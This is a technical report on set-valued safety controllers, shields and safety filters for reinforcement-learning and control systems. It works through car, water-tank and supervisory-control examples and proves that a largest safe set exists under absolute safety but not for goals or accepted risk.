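# Safety controllers that permit sets of actions, and the policies that choose among them

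## Task policies, safety controllers and safety filters

A safety controller is a rule that lists the actions a system may take in each state. A second rule, the task policy, chooses among them to achieve a goal such as delivering a parcel or docking a spacecraft. Engineers separate the two because the component that performs a task best is often a neural network that nobody can fully verify, whereas a rule about which actions are allowed can be small enough to prove correct. Control theory, machine learning and formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from mathematical models) all have versions of this idea under different names.

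### Reinforcement learning and its standard model

Much of the recent work concerns reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which the agent chooses an action and the environment returns a reward and an observation of the new state. Over many episodes, the agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as the agent can find. To do this, it must balance exploitation (repeating what has earned reward so far) against exploration (trying other actions to see what happens).

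Exploration makes safety difficult because an agent that does not yet know what an action does will sometimes discover that it is dangerous only by taking it. A penalty for accidents discourages the agent from repeating them, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee safety, even after training. They sort the remedies into three groups: reshaping the reward, adding a separate cost function, and blocking unsafe actions while the system runs, as safety controllers do.

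The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a starting state s₀, and a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flies over a grid in a southwest wind. If it heads north from one cell, it reaches the cell above with probability p, and the wind pushes it diagonally into a building with probability 1 − p.

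For learning, the model also needs a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π is the total it can expect to collect:

V^π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value, usually without knowing T in advance.

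In this sum, a crash counts like any other poor result, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. A limit on expected cost has a similar weakness, because it still allows rare catastrophes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes safety a separate constraint. It defines a set of failure states and requires that the agent never enter the set, with probability 1. The agent maximises reward only among policies that meet this condition.

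### A car and a wall

In a small example, a car is d cells from a wall and moves at speed v, a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step it accelerates, holds its speed or brakes, which changes v by +1, 0 or −1 within those limits. It then moves forward v′ cells, where v′ is its new speed. The car crashes if d falls below 0. Each action has exactly one result in a given state.

The table shows what happens when a car moving at v = 2 takes each action for one step and then brakes as hard as possible, which is the safest thing it can do after that step.

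| Distance | Accelerate (v′ = 3) | Hold (v′ = 2) | Brake (v′ = 1) | Permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 6 | stops at d = 0 | stops at d = 3 | stops at d = 5 | accelerate, hold, brake |
| d = 3 | crashes one step later | stops at d = 0 | stops at d = 2 | hold, brake |
| d = 2 | crashes at once | crashes one step later | stops at d = 1 | brake |
| d = 0 | crashes at once | crashes at once | crashes at once | none |

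In the entry for holding at d = 2, the car moves two cells and ends at d = 0, touching the wall but not through it. This is not yet a failure, but the car's speed is still 2, and even full braking would carry it one more cell. A rule that checked only the next step would allow this move, after which no safe action would remain. Könighofer and colleagues call such a state dangerous rather than unsafe, because the failure has not happened yet but the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding it.

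### Three functions

The three rules differ in what goes in and what comes out.

| Rule | Form | Output | The car at d = 3, v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | π: S → A | one action | accelerate, if the policy cares only for speed |
| Safety controller | C: S → 2^A | a set of actions | {hold, brake} |
| Safety filter | φ: S × A → A | one action, given a proposed one | hold for hold, brake for brake, and either of them for accelerate |

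The symbol 2^A stands for the set of all subsets of A. The car has three actions, so there are eight possible subsets, from the empty set to the set of all three. A task policy may also be stochastic, assigning a probability to each action.

The form C: S → 2^A guarantees nothing by itself. Brorholt and colleagues apply the word "shield" to any function of this kind, and a function that allowed every action everywhere would qualify. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, build the guarantee into the definition. Given a set G of acceptable states, C is a safety controller for G only if every path that starts where C applies and follows its permitted actions stays in G forever, whatever disturbances occur. Controllers in their general definition may consult the whole history of states, but for the requirement "never leave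 G" the current state is enough. (Where some risk of failure is acceptable, the risk already spent on the way can matter too.)

A task policy π complies with C if it always chooses from the permitted set, that is, if π(s) ∈ C(s) in every state s. A stochastic policy complies if every action to which it gives a positive probability lies in C(s). The term "complies" comes from *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015), where a set-valued controller is sound if every policy that complies with it has the required property. Once someone has verified that C is sound, the task policy's internal workings can be opaque, as long as its actions stay in the permitted set.

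Many controllers are sound for the same requirement, and they differ in how much they allow. Corsi and colleagues rank C as at least as permissive as C′ if C applies wherever C′ does and C′(s) ⊆ C(s) in each of those states. For the car, a controller that allows only braking is less permissive than the one in the table. The order is partial, so some pairs have no ranking. If one controller allows only hold at d = 3 and another allows only brake there, neither contains the other. For absolute safety this matters little, because one controller contains all the others. *Compositional Abstraction-based Synthesis for Interconnected Systems* (2020) uses this same state-by-state containment to define the maximal safety controller.

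A numerical score can rank any two controllers, but it requires a judgement about what each action is worth. Dräger and colleagues add a penalty whenever a controller disallows an action, with higher penalties for actions that matter more, and look for the controller with the lowest total. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011), Bouyer, Markey and colleagues score a controller by the average number or weight of the transitions it blocks.

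C(s) must also never be empty in a state the system can reach. Corsi and colleagues call a controller that meets this requirement nonblocking. Such a controller has to forbid any action after which some disturbance could lead to a state with no permitted actions. In the car example, C(s) is empty at d = 0, v = 2, but this does no harm because no permitted action leads there. Holding at d = 2 would lead there, so the controller forbids it.

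The set of permitted actions can also become empty when designers combine requirements. Suppose one controller keeps a system out of state f and another keeps it out of state g. A designer could try to satisfy both requirements by allowing only the actions that both controllers permit. Corsi and colleagues give a seven-state example in which each controller always permits at least one action, but at one state they have no permitted action in common. The designer then has to remove every action that leads to that state, and do the same for any other state that is left with no actions as a result.

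Sometimes no action is safe at the outset. Könighofer and colleagues say that no shield exists in that case and that the practical answer is to lower the requirement. If a running system enters a state where the controller permits no action, they suggest a predefined action such as braking or landing, or else the safest action still available. Brorholt and colleagues build a similar fallback into the controller itself. Their shield normally allows each action that has a high enough chance of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose chance is within a small margin of the best. C(s) is therefore never empty, but in those states the permitted set no longer carries the original guarantee.

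### Why one rule gives an action and the other a set

A system has to do something at each step, so a task policy must select one action, either directly or by drawing from a distribution. A safety requirement such as "never cross the wall" rules out some futures but doesn't rank the rest. At d = 6 and v = 2, all three actions satisfy it, including both braking and accelerating. A controller that returns only one action there excludes the other two without a safety reason.

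The loss multiplies from state to state. In the six states with v = 2 and d from 1 to 6, the permitted sets contain 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 actions, so 24 deterministic policies comply on those states alone. A controller that always brakes leaves only one policy, which is poor for reaching the destination.

A fair objection to permitting sets of actions is that allowing only one action per state loses no reward if the task is known and will not change, provided someone can find the right action. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, study a system that must stay safe and, within that limit, earn as much reward as possible. They prove that a best policy exists which gives a single action per state and depends only on the current state. They also object that a shield added after training does not guarantee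 the best reward and must stay in place for as long as the system runs.

Permitting a set of actions in each state is useful when the task is unknown, unfinished or liable to change. A learner needs to explore before anyone knows which policy is best. Dräger and colleagues want controllers that can handle unexpected changes at runtime, such as an action becoming unavailable or a new constraint making some actions preferable. A controller that permits only one action per state leaves no alternative in these cases. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's specification is independent of the agent's learning objective, so the same permitted sets can serve a car tuned for speed and a car tuned for fuel economy. This independence also saves computation. In the drone example, the shield's model can omit the temperature and even the destination, because neither affects whether the drone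 hits a building.

### From a set to a filter and back

Many existing systems have no slot for a list of permitted actions. They produce one command and expect something to carry it out. A safety filter fits between the two. To build one from a safety controller, let permitted actions through and add a substitute for the others:

φ(s, a) = a if a ∈ C(s); otherwise φ(s, a) = some action b ∈ C(s)

Corsi and colleagues prove that any safe filter that never intervenes unnecessarily must have this form, with C the most permissive nonblocking controller. The filter has to refuse any action outside C(s) because it might lead to a failure; otherwise a larger safe controller could have allowed it. Changing an action inside C(s) would be an unnecessary intervention, since the action is harmless. Oh and colleagues define a "perfect" filter by the same two conditions, that its output is always a safe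 action and that it leaves every safe action unchanged.

Neither condition determines which substitute to use. At d = 3 and v = 2, a filter that blocks acceleration may return hold or brake. Holding leaves the car at d = 1 with v = 2, and braking leaves it at d = 2 with v = 1. Both are safe, but which is better depends on the task, and the safety controller has no information about the task. On the six states with v = 2 and d from 1 to 6, the same permitted sets allow eight different filters.

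Corsi and colleagues return the permitted action nearest to the proposed one (for the car, hold), but warn that this doesn't guarantee good long-run results. They regard choosing the best substitute as an open problem. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the choice to the task policy. Their agent learns a score for every action, so when its highest-scoring action is outside the permitted set, it can take the highest-scoring action inside. This works only if the agent can see the set. If a filter returns only one action, the agent doesn't learn which other actions were permitted or, unless it is told, that the filter changed its action. This can disturb learning, and the remedies are called masking, replacement and projection.

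For a stochastic proposal, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, remove the forbidden actions and rescale the remaining probabilities. A car at d = 3 that proposes to accelerate with probability 0.5, hold with 0.3 and brake with 0.2 would hold with probability 0.6 and brake with 0.4. If the proposal gives no probability to safe actions, the rule spreads the probability evenly over the safe actions.

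Heck and colleagues also define the conversion in the other direction. Given a filter, take the actions it leaves alone:

C(s) = { a ∈ A : φ(s, a) = a }

Converting a filter to sets of permitted actions loses the substitution rule, so converting back may produce a different filter. For example, all eight filters for the car yield the same sets. Heck and colleagues meet the same ambiguity in a more general setting and remove it by fixing one standard way to replace refused choices. Converting a set to a filter and back recovers the original set exactly, because the filter never leaves a refused action unchanged.

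The recovered set can also leave out safe actions. For example, at d = 3 and v = 2, a filter might replace hold with brake, and replace both brake and accelerate with hold. The car stays safe, but the filter replaces every action, so the recovered set is empty. Nobody would build this filter on purpose, but overcautious filters also replace some safe actions, and the sets recovered from them omit those actions. The second condition on a perfect filter rules out both kinds of filter.

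The practical advantage of a filter, which offsets these losses, is that nobody has to list the permitted actions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) breaks a typical filter into a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy, and an intervention mechanism that decides when and how the fallback applies. The monitor can test just the proposed action. This hardly matters for a car with three actions, but a complete list is impossible for a robot arm with a continuous range of forces at every joint, and a test may be the only option.

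### Other names for the same objects

In this report, a safety controller permits a set of actions. Work on runtime assurance, which protects aircraft and other machines from untested control software, uses the term in an incompatible sense, for a backup that issues one command at a time. Miller and colleagues write of a "backup (or safety) controller" and study the switching policy that chooses, at each step, between it and the untrusted controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses the term in the same way for the long-established Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. So does the survey *Physical AI* (2026), in which a filter accepts commands inside the safe set and "invokes a safety controller at the boundary". In this report's terms, all of these backups are fallback policies. *RECREG* (2026) uses terms closer to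 these, with a "task policy" and a "backup" policy that train side by side.

A fallback policy does not specify when to switch to it. Miller and colleagues show that popular switching rules can act too late, when inertia or delay means the backup can no longer keep the system safe. In the car example, this would be switching to braking at d = 0 and v = 2. A set-valued safety controller includes the switching rule, because it does not permit the action that leads to that state.

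Control theorists often use "controller" to mean a set-valued map, which assigns each state a set of permitted actions. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) define it this way in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, and call the states where the controller permits at least one action its domain. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses the term "set-valued safe action map". *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) uses "control envelope", which covers all correct control strategies, whereas ordinary synthesis would produce one. Supervisory control theory, an older branch, studies high-level controllers that disable some of the actions of lower-level ones. Könighofer and colleagues place shields within its framework.

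Formal methods usually treats the problem as a game against the environment, so the common term is "strategy". According to *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012), the term "permissive strategy" goes back to work by Bernet and colleagues on a class of infinite games. They used it for a nondeterministic winning strategy that includes the behaviour of every winning strategy that depends only on the current position. Bouyer and colleagues use "nondeterministic strategy", and Dräger and colleagues use "multi-strategy". A nondeterministic strategy in this sense allows several actions without assigning them probabilities, so "nondeterministic" does not mean random.

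Of these terms, "shield" has the least settled meaning. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield maps a state to a set of actions. For Corsi and colleagues, it maps a state and a proposed action to an action, which makes it a filter. Könighofer and colleagues use both meanings and distinguish them by when the shield acts. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and a post-shield corrects the choice afterwards. Oh and colleagues instead reserve "shield" for rules computed on a finite, simplified model and "safety filter" for rules that act on the original system.

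Safety controllers can be extended with probabilities in two ways that look similar. The first, noted by Heck and colleagues, gives each state a set of permitted probability distributions over actions. For example, a car might be allowed to accelerate with probability at most 0.1. The second, which Dräger and colleagues call a randomised multi-strategy, draws the set of permitted actions at random. In their example, a robot may be allowed to go either east or south (with probability 0.5), only south (0.3) or only east (0.2). A policy that picks each direction half the time complies if it goes south on 40% of the occasions when both are allowed. A policy that goes east 80% of the time cannot comply, because east is allowed only 70% of the time.

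## Proofs for absolute safety: one largest permitted set

Suppose a safety controller can observe a system's exact state and must keep the system from ever entering a failure state. Many controllers may meet this requirement, and one of them permits every action that any of the others permits. The proof is short, and a simple algorithm finds this controller in any finite model.

Let F be the set of failure states, and let Next(s, a) be the set of states that can follow action a in state s, meaning every s′ with T(s, a, s′) > 0. Absolute safety does not depend on how large these probabilities are, because a failure always happens after finitely many steps, and in a finite model every finite path that a policy can take has positive probability. A policy therefore avoids F with probability 1 exactly when no path it can take reaches F.

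### The union of safe sets

A set X of non-failure states is safe if each state s in X has at least one action a with Next(s, a) ⊆ X. For the car approaching a wall, the stopped states form a safe set, because a stopped car can stay where it is. The states with speed 0 or 1 form a larger safe set, because braking from speed 1 stops the car at once.

Let X and Y be two safe sets. From any state in X, some action is certain to keep the system in X, and therefore in the union of X and Y. The same holds for Y, so the union is safe. This argument works for any number of sets, so the union W of all safe sets is also safe. W contains every safe set, so it is the unique largest safe set.

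The intersection of two safe sets, however, may not be safe. Suppose a robot at a junction must enter either the left room or the right room, and can stay in whichever it enters. The junction and the left room form a safe set, and so do the junction and the right room. Their intersection is the junction alone, where the robot cannot stay. The same problem arises in Corsi and colleagues' seven-state example, where two controllers have no permitted action in common.

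The largest safe set gives a safety controller directly:

C\*(s) = { a ∈ A : Next(s, a) ⊆ W } for s in W, and C\*(s) = ∅ for every other s

C\* is safe for a system that starts anywhere in W. Because W is a safe set, C\*(s) contains at least one action for every state s in W. Whichever permitted action the task policy takes, and however the environment responds, the next state is also in W. By induction, the system never leaves W, which contains no failure states.

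A check of one step can guarantee that a controller is safe for all time. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2010) states that a controller is safe forever if and only if, wherever it permits an action, the current state is acceptable and every state that can follow a permitted action is one where the controller again permits something. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) defines a safety controller by this one-step condition. For a finite model, a computer can check the condition by going through the states one at a time.

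The check covers only one step, but it compares the next state with W rather than with the non-failure states. C\* therefore forbids the car to hold its speed at d = 2 and v = 2, because the next state is outside W even though it is not yet a failure.

No safe controller permits more than C\*. To prove this, let C be any safe controller that never runs out of actions, and let D be the set of states where it permits at least one. Girard's rule implies that D contains no failure states and that every permitted action leads back into D. So D is a safe set, and therefore D ⊆ W. If C permits action a in state s, then Next(s, a) ⊆ D ⊆ W, so C\* also permits a. Therefore C(s) ⊆ C\*(s) in every state s.

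### Why memory does not help

The controllers described so far use only the current state. A controller that also used the past might permit more actions. Oh and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe from every state in W must comply with C\*, but their proof covers only stationary policies, which ignore the past. A small change to the proof extends it to policies that use the past.

Let R be the set of states from which some policy, with unlimited memory, is certain to avoid failure. Take a state s in R and any action a that such a policy might take first. For each state s′ that can follow, the rest of the policy is a policy with memory that is certain to avoid failure from s′, so s′ is also in R. R is therefore a safe set, so R ⊆ W. No policy, even with unlimited memory, is certain to avoid failure from a state outside W. Inside W, any action that C\* forbids might take the system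 outside W on the next step, so memory cannot make that action safe either.

Heck and colleagues consider shields that may use the whole history and policies that may randomise. They show that when the accepted risk is zero, a shield that looks only at the current state makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. They also show that when some risk is acceptable, no shield can always do both.

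### The backward algorithm

The definition of W as a union does not give a practical way to find it, because a model with n states has 2ⁿ subsets to test. The usual method starts with too many states and removes the bad ones:

1. Let X₀ be the set of all non-failure states.
2. From Xᵢ, remove every state in which no action is certain to keep the system in Xᵢ. Call the result Xᵢ₊₁.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.

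Ait Si and colleagues call this fixed-point algorithm the classical approach. Their version records state-action pairs in each round, so it yields both the set and the permitted actions.

The algorithm stops because a finite model has finitely many states to remove. The final set is safe, since each remaining state has an action that is certain to stay inside. It also contains every safe set Y. X₀ contains Y, and if Xᵢ contains Y, then each state in Y has an action that is certain to stay in Y and so in Xᵢ, which means the next round removes no state of Y. Since the final set is safe and contains every safe set, it is W.

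*GenSys* (2021), which describes a tool for computing controllers of this kind, proves that the intermediate set Xᵢ contains exactly the states from which a controller can avoid failure for at least i steps. Stopping early at Xᵢ therefore gives a set that is too large and guarantees safety for only i steps. A safe set smaller than W, found by any method, guarantees safety permanently but permits less. Girard points out that the algorithm may never stop if the set of acceptable states is infinite, which is one difficulty with continuous states.

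The round in which the algorithm removes a state also gives a lower bound on the probability of failure from that state. If the algorithm removes a state in round k, every action there has a possible successor that was already removed. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. Under any policy, a system starting from that state fails within k steps with probability at least pᵏ.

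### The car's largest safe set

The car's distance d from the wall never increases, so the model is finite from any starting point. Braking is always the safest choice because it leaves the car slower and farther from the wall than any other action would. The table gives, for each speed, the smallest distance from which the car can avoid hitting the wall.

| After | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
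|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start (X₀) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| round 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The first round removes three states, d = 0 with v = 2 and d = 0 or 1 with v = 3, because even full braking from them takes the car through the wall. The second round removes d = 2 with v = 3, because braking there leads to d = 0 with v = 2, which the first round removed. The third round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops with four states removed.

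After k rounds, the smallest distance is the ground the car covers in k steps of full braking. A car at speed v covers v − 1 cells on the first step, v − 2 on the second, and so on until it stops. The total is v(v − 1)/2, so the largest safe set is

W = { (d, v) : d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 }

An action that gives new speed v′ moves the car to distance d − v′. C\* permits it if the new state is in W, that is, if d − v′ ≥ v′(v′ − 1)/2. Adding v′ to both sides gives the rule for actions:

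d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2

For new speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the car needs a distance of at least 0, 1, 3 and 6, respectively. The controller consists of only these four minimum distances. They give the same permitted sets found earlier by trying each action and then braking, including the set at d = 6 and v = 2, where accelerating leaves just enough room to stop.

A small change to the model shows how strict absolute safety is. Suppose that each time a car brakes, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the brakes slip and its speed stays the same. No moving car is then certain to stop, so the algorithm removes every state with v > 0. Only stopped cars remain, and C\* never allows them to start. W excludes even a car at speed 1 that is 100 cells from the wall, although if it braked at every step it would crash only if the brakes slipped 101 times in a row, which has probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁶. Heck and colleagues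 note that classical shields may block most actions for this reason.

### Supervisors and the largest controllable language

The idea of a largest permitted set is much older than shields for reinforcement learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that change through separate events, such as a part arriving at a machine, or the machine starting work or breaking down. They called the component that restricts such a system a supervisor.

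A supervisor can prevent some events, such as a machine starting, but not others, such as a breakdown. After each sequence of events, it enables a set of possible next events, which must include all those it cannot prevent. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that "supervisor" was meant to distinguish an agent that disables events from a controller, which conventionally forces them. A supervisor that disabled everything it could would often satisfy the safety requirement trivially, so the theory looks for the one that satisfies it while disabling the least.

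In this theory a language is a set of event sequences. Let L contain every sequence the system can produce, let K contain the sequences a designer would accept, and write K̄ for K together with all the beginnings of its sequences. K is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

where Σᵤ is the set of events that the supervisor cannot prevent. In words, if such an event can happen after an acceptable beginning, the result must be acceptable too. The union of controllable languages is controllable, so every K contains a largest controllable language. The reasoning is the same as for safe sets.

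*On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1987) finds this largest language by starting from the acceptable sequences and repeating one operation until nothing changes, much as the backward algorithm does with states. According to the survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989), the procedure needs at most mn rounds if the models of the system and the requirement have m and n states.

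The survey illustrates the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway is one-way and admits only one of the two animals, and the supervisor can close every doorway except one. The animals must never share a room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms, room 2 for the cat and room 4 for the mouse. The second condition goes beyond safety as used here, because it concerns what the system can still reach. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in room 4 and lets the cat use the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse use rooms 0, 3 and 4.

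Wonham and colleagues trace the idea back to linear control theory, which already had controlled invariant subspaces and a largest one among them. The theory still met resistance at first. One journal's reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the main paper appeared only in the third journal its authors tried.

The proofs also show why the controller must be able to see the state. If a controller cannot observe some events, the union of two acceptable solutions may not be acceptable, and a single best solution need not exist. Suppose a robot starts in the first of two rooms, and its controller cannot tell the rooms apart or see which action the robot takes. In the first room, jumping is harmless and walking leads to the second room. In the second room, walking is harmless and jumping is fatal. Permitting only walking is safe, and so is permitting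 only jumping, but a controller that permits both lets the robot walk into the second room and then jump. The proof for safe sets does not apply here because it requires an action suited to a set that contains the current state, and this controller cannot tell which state the robot is in.

### Viability theory

Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a related theory for continuous-time systems and set it out in the 1991 book *Viability Theory*. Aubin starts with a set of acceptable states and looks for those from which the system can stay in the set forever. These states form the viability kernel, which corresponds to W.

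In continuous time, a control is admissible in a state if the resulting velocity does not point out of the set. This condition replaces the discrete-time check on the next step. Aubin's regulation map assigns to each state the set of all admissible controls, so its output is a permitted set, as with C\*.

For a car that can brake with deceleration at most b, the viability kernel contains the states where the distance d is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2b). The regulation map allows any acceleration when d is greater than this, but only full braking when a moving car is exactly at this distance. Basic viability theory requires only that some trajectory stays in the set, and it doesn't include disturbances. Later versions, and the games used to build shields, add an opponent.

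### The 2017 shield as a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied these ideas to learning agents. They wanted a shield that would interfere with the agent only when safety required it. They built it from two automata, finite machines that change state as they read a sequence of observations and actions.

The first automaton represents the safety requirement and enters an error state when the agent violates it. The second represents what the designer knows about the environment. This abstraction can omit details and probabilities, but it must allow everything the real environment can do. It enters its own error state if the environment does something the designer ruled out.

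Running the two automata together gives a game between the environment and the system. In each turn, the environment chooses an observation, then the system chooses an action. The system loses if it violates the requirement while the environment's behavior still fits the abstraction. If the environment breaks the abstraction first, the system wins, since a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such outcomes into a single "paradise state".

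The winning region is the set of game states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does. It is the largest safe set of the game, and the backward algorithm finds it. In game state g, after observation l, the shield permits

{ a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

where δ gives the next game state and W is the winning region. This is the rule for C\* again, except that the environment moves before the system rather than after it. Alshiekh and colleagues also build a version that corrects a proposed action. If the agent supplies a ranking of actions, this version takes the first one that is permitted, which gives the agent some say over the substitute.

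Their proof of correctness follows the induction given earlier. The shield starts in the winning region, and for every possible observation some action leads back into it. The shield therefore always permits at least one action, and the agent cannot violate the requirement unless the environment first behaves in a way the abstraction rules out.

Because the shield is built without knowledge of the real MDP, it may forbid an action that would have been harmless. To prove minimum interference, Alshiekh and colleagues must show that forbidding the action was still necessary. They construct a second MDP that also fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives equal probability in each state to every continuation the abstraction allows. The shield forbids an action only if the environment could then force a violation within finitely many steps. In the second MDP, the steps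 leading to that violation have positive probability whatever the agent does later, so a shield that permitted the action would be unsafe there. Since the abstraction and the observations fit both MDPs, the shield must forbid the action in both.

The shield is the least restrictive one that is safe in every environment the abstraction covers. A shield with a more precise model might permit more actions.

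### A water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy. It has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the shield does not need this information.

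The valve rule depends on past actions, so the water level alone does not determine which actions are safe. At 50 litres, an agent may close a valve that has been open for ten seconds but not one that opened a second ago. The state therefore also includes a record of the valve's current setting and whether the valve has held it for one second, two seconds, or three or more, which gives six possible records. The automaton for the safety requirement updates this record as it reads the agent's actions.

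Once the state includes the record, the requirement "hold each setting for three seconds" becomes "never enter an error state", and the theorem that no further memory helps applies to the enlarged state. The same method works for any safety requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, because a known procedure translates such requirements into automata. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues use a grid world in which a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and the automaton counts those steps.

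The water tank's game has 602 states, counting all violations as one state and all breaches of the abstraction as another. Computing the shield took less than a second. Most of the states are winning. The others can be worked out by arithmetic in whole litres, with levels from 1 to 99 counted as safe.

The level may rise by up to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and fall by up to 1 litre a second while it is closed. The first round of the backward algorithm removes states where the valve has to keep its setting and a violation could occur in the next second. One such state is a level of 98 with a valve that opened two seconds ago. The second round removes states that could lead to these, such as a level of 96 with a valve that opened one second ago. The third round removes nothing.

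The permitted settings follow from what remains:

| Record of the valve | Permitted next setting |
|---|---|
| open for one or two seconds | open |
| closed for one or two seconds | closed |
| open for three seconds or more | open if the level is at most 97; closed if it is at least 4 |
| closed for three seconds or more | closed if the level is at least 2; open if it is at most 93 |

Alshiekh and colleagues report the limits of 93 and 4 litres, which follow from how long the valve must stay open or closed. Once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres while none flow out. Opening is therefore safe at 93 litres, where the level can reach at most 99, but not at 94, where it could reach 100. Once the valve closes, the tank may lose 3 litres before the valve can open again, so closing is safe only at 4 litres or more.

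The learning agent may need to see the record too. If it sees only the water level, the permitted set will appear to change for no reason. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the agent receives the shield's state along with the environment's, and their argument that learning still converges depends on this assumption. The agent does not need the shield's state when the requirement concerns only the present and the latest observation determines the state of the abstraction.

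### What the model must cover

All these proofs concern a model, and they carry over to the real system only if the model includes every transition the real system can make. Next_real(s, a) is the set of states that can really follow action a in state s. If Next_real(s, a) ⊆ Next(s, a) for every state and action, then any action that is certain to keep the model in W also keeps the real system in W. Meyer and colleagues use this principle to control systems too complex to model exactly. They compute a set that is certain to contain all the real outcomes and build the controller from it.

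The inclusion allows a model to have too many transitions but not too few. Extra transitions only make the controller less permissive. If an engineer thinks the tank's inflow might reach 3 litres a second, the level could rise by 9 litres before the valve can close, and the limit for opening falls from 93 to 90. If the real inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second, the tank is still safe, but the agent can no longer open the valve when the level is between 90 and 93.

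A transition missing from the model can remove the guarantee altogether. Suppose the model gives a maximum inflow of 2 litres a second and the real maximum is 3. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and with no outflow the level goes to 96, then 99, then past the top of the tank. The level would show after one second that the model was wrong, but preventing the overflow would require closing the valve early, which breaks the three-second rule. In the game, the system has already won by then, because the environment has made a move that the abstraction rules out.

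Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model of the environment. They argue that a model is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, because without one nobody can know which actions to forbid. The model can still be much simpler than the environment, with finitely many states even when the environment has infinitely many.

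## Proofs for goals and accepted risk: no single largest set

A largest permitted set exists for absolute safety because the union of any two safe sets is safe. The union argument can fail when a system must eventually reach a goal, when several controllers act without consulting each other, or when some probability of failure is acceptable. In those cases, there can be many correct controllers, none of which permits everything the others permit.

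### Waiting forever

Suppose a robot at a door can either wait or go. Waiting changes nothing, and going takes the robot through the door to its goal. The only requirement is that the robot eventually goes through. For any number n, a controller can permit both actions for the first n steps and only going after that. Every compliant policy reaches the goal within n + 1 steps.

A controller that permits everything these controllers permit must allow waiting at every step. A policy that always waits would comply with it but never reach the goal, so no correct controller contains all the others. No correct controller is maximal either, because each must forbid waiting at some step, and another that forbids it one step later permits more.

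Safety requirements don't have this problem because a run that violates one does so at a definite step. If a controller rules out every finite run that ends in failure, no infinite run can fail. When the robot waits forever, there is no step at which the run fails, because the robot could still go later.

A deadline turns the goal into a safety requirement. If the robot must go through the door within 10 steps and the state includes a clock, the largest controller permits both actions for the first nine steps and only going on the tenth. But a deadline of 11 steps would permit more, and the original requirement sets no upper limit on the deadline.

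### Covering every memoryless strategy

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves that almost every requirement that goes beyond safety also lacks a single largest strategy. The paper studies parity games, in which a controller and its environment move through a finite graph forever. Each position has a number, its priority, and the controller wins if the smallest priority that recurs forever is even. Many requirements about infinite runs, such as "return to the charger again and again", can take this form. A strategy may allow several moves from the same position, and one strategy is larger than another if it allows all the same runs and more.

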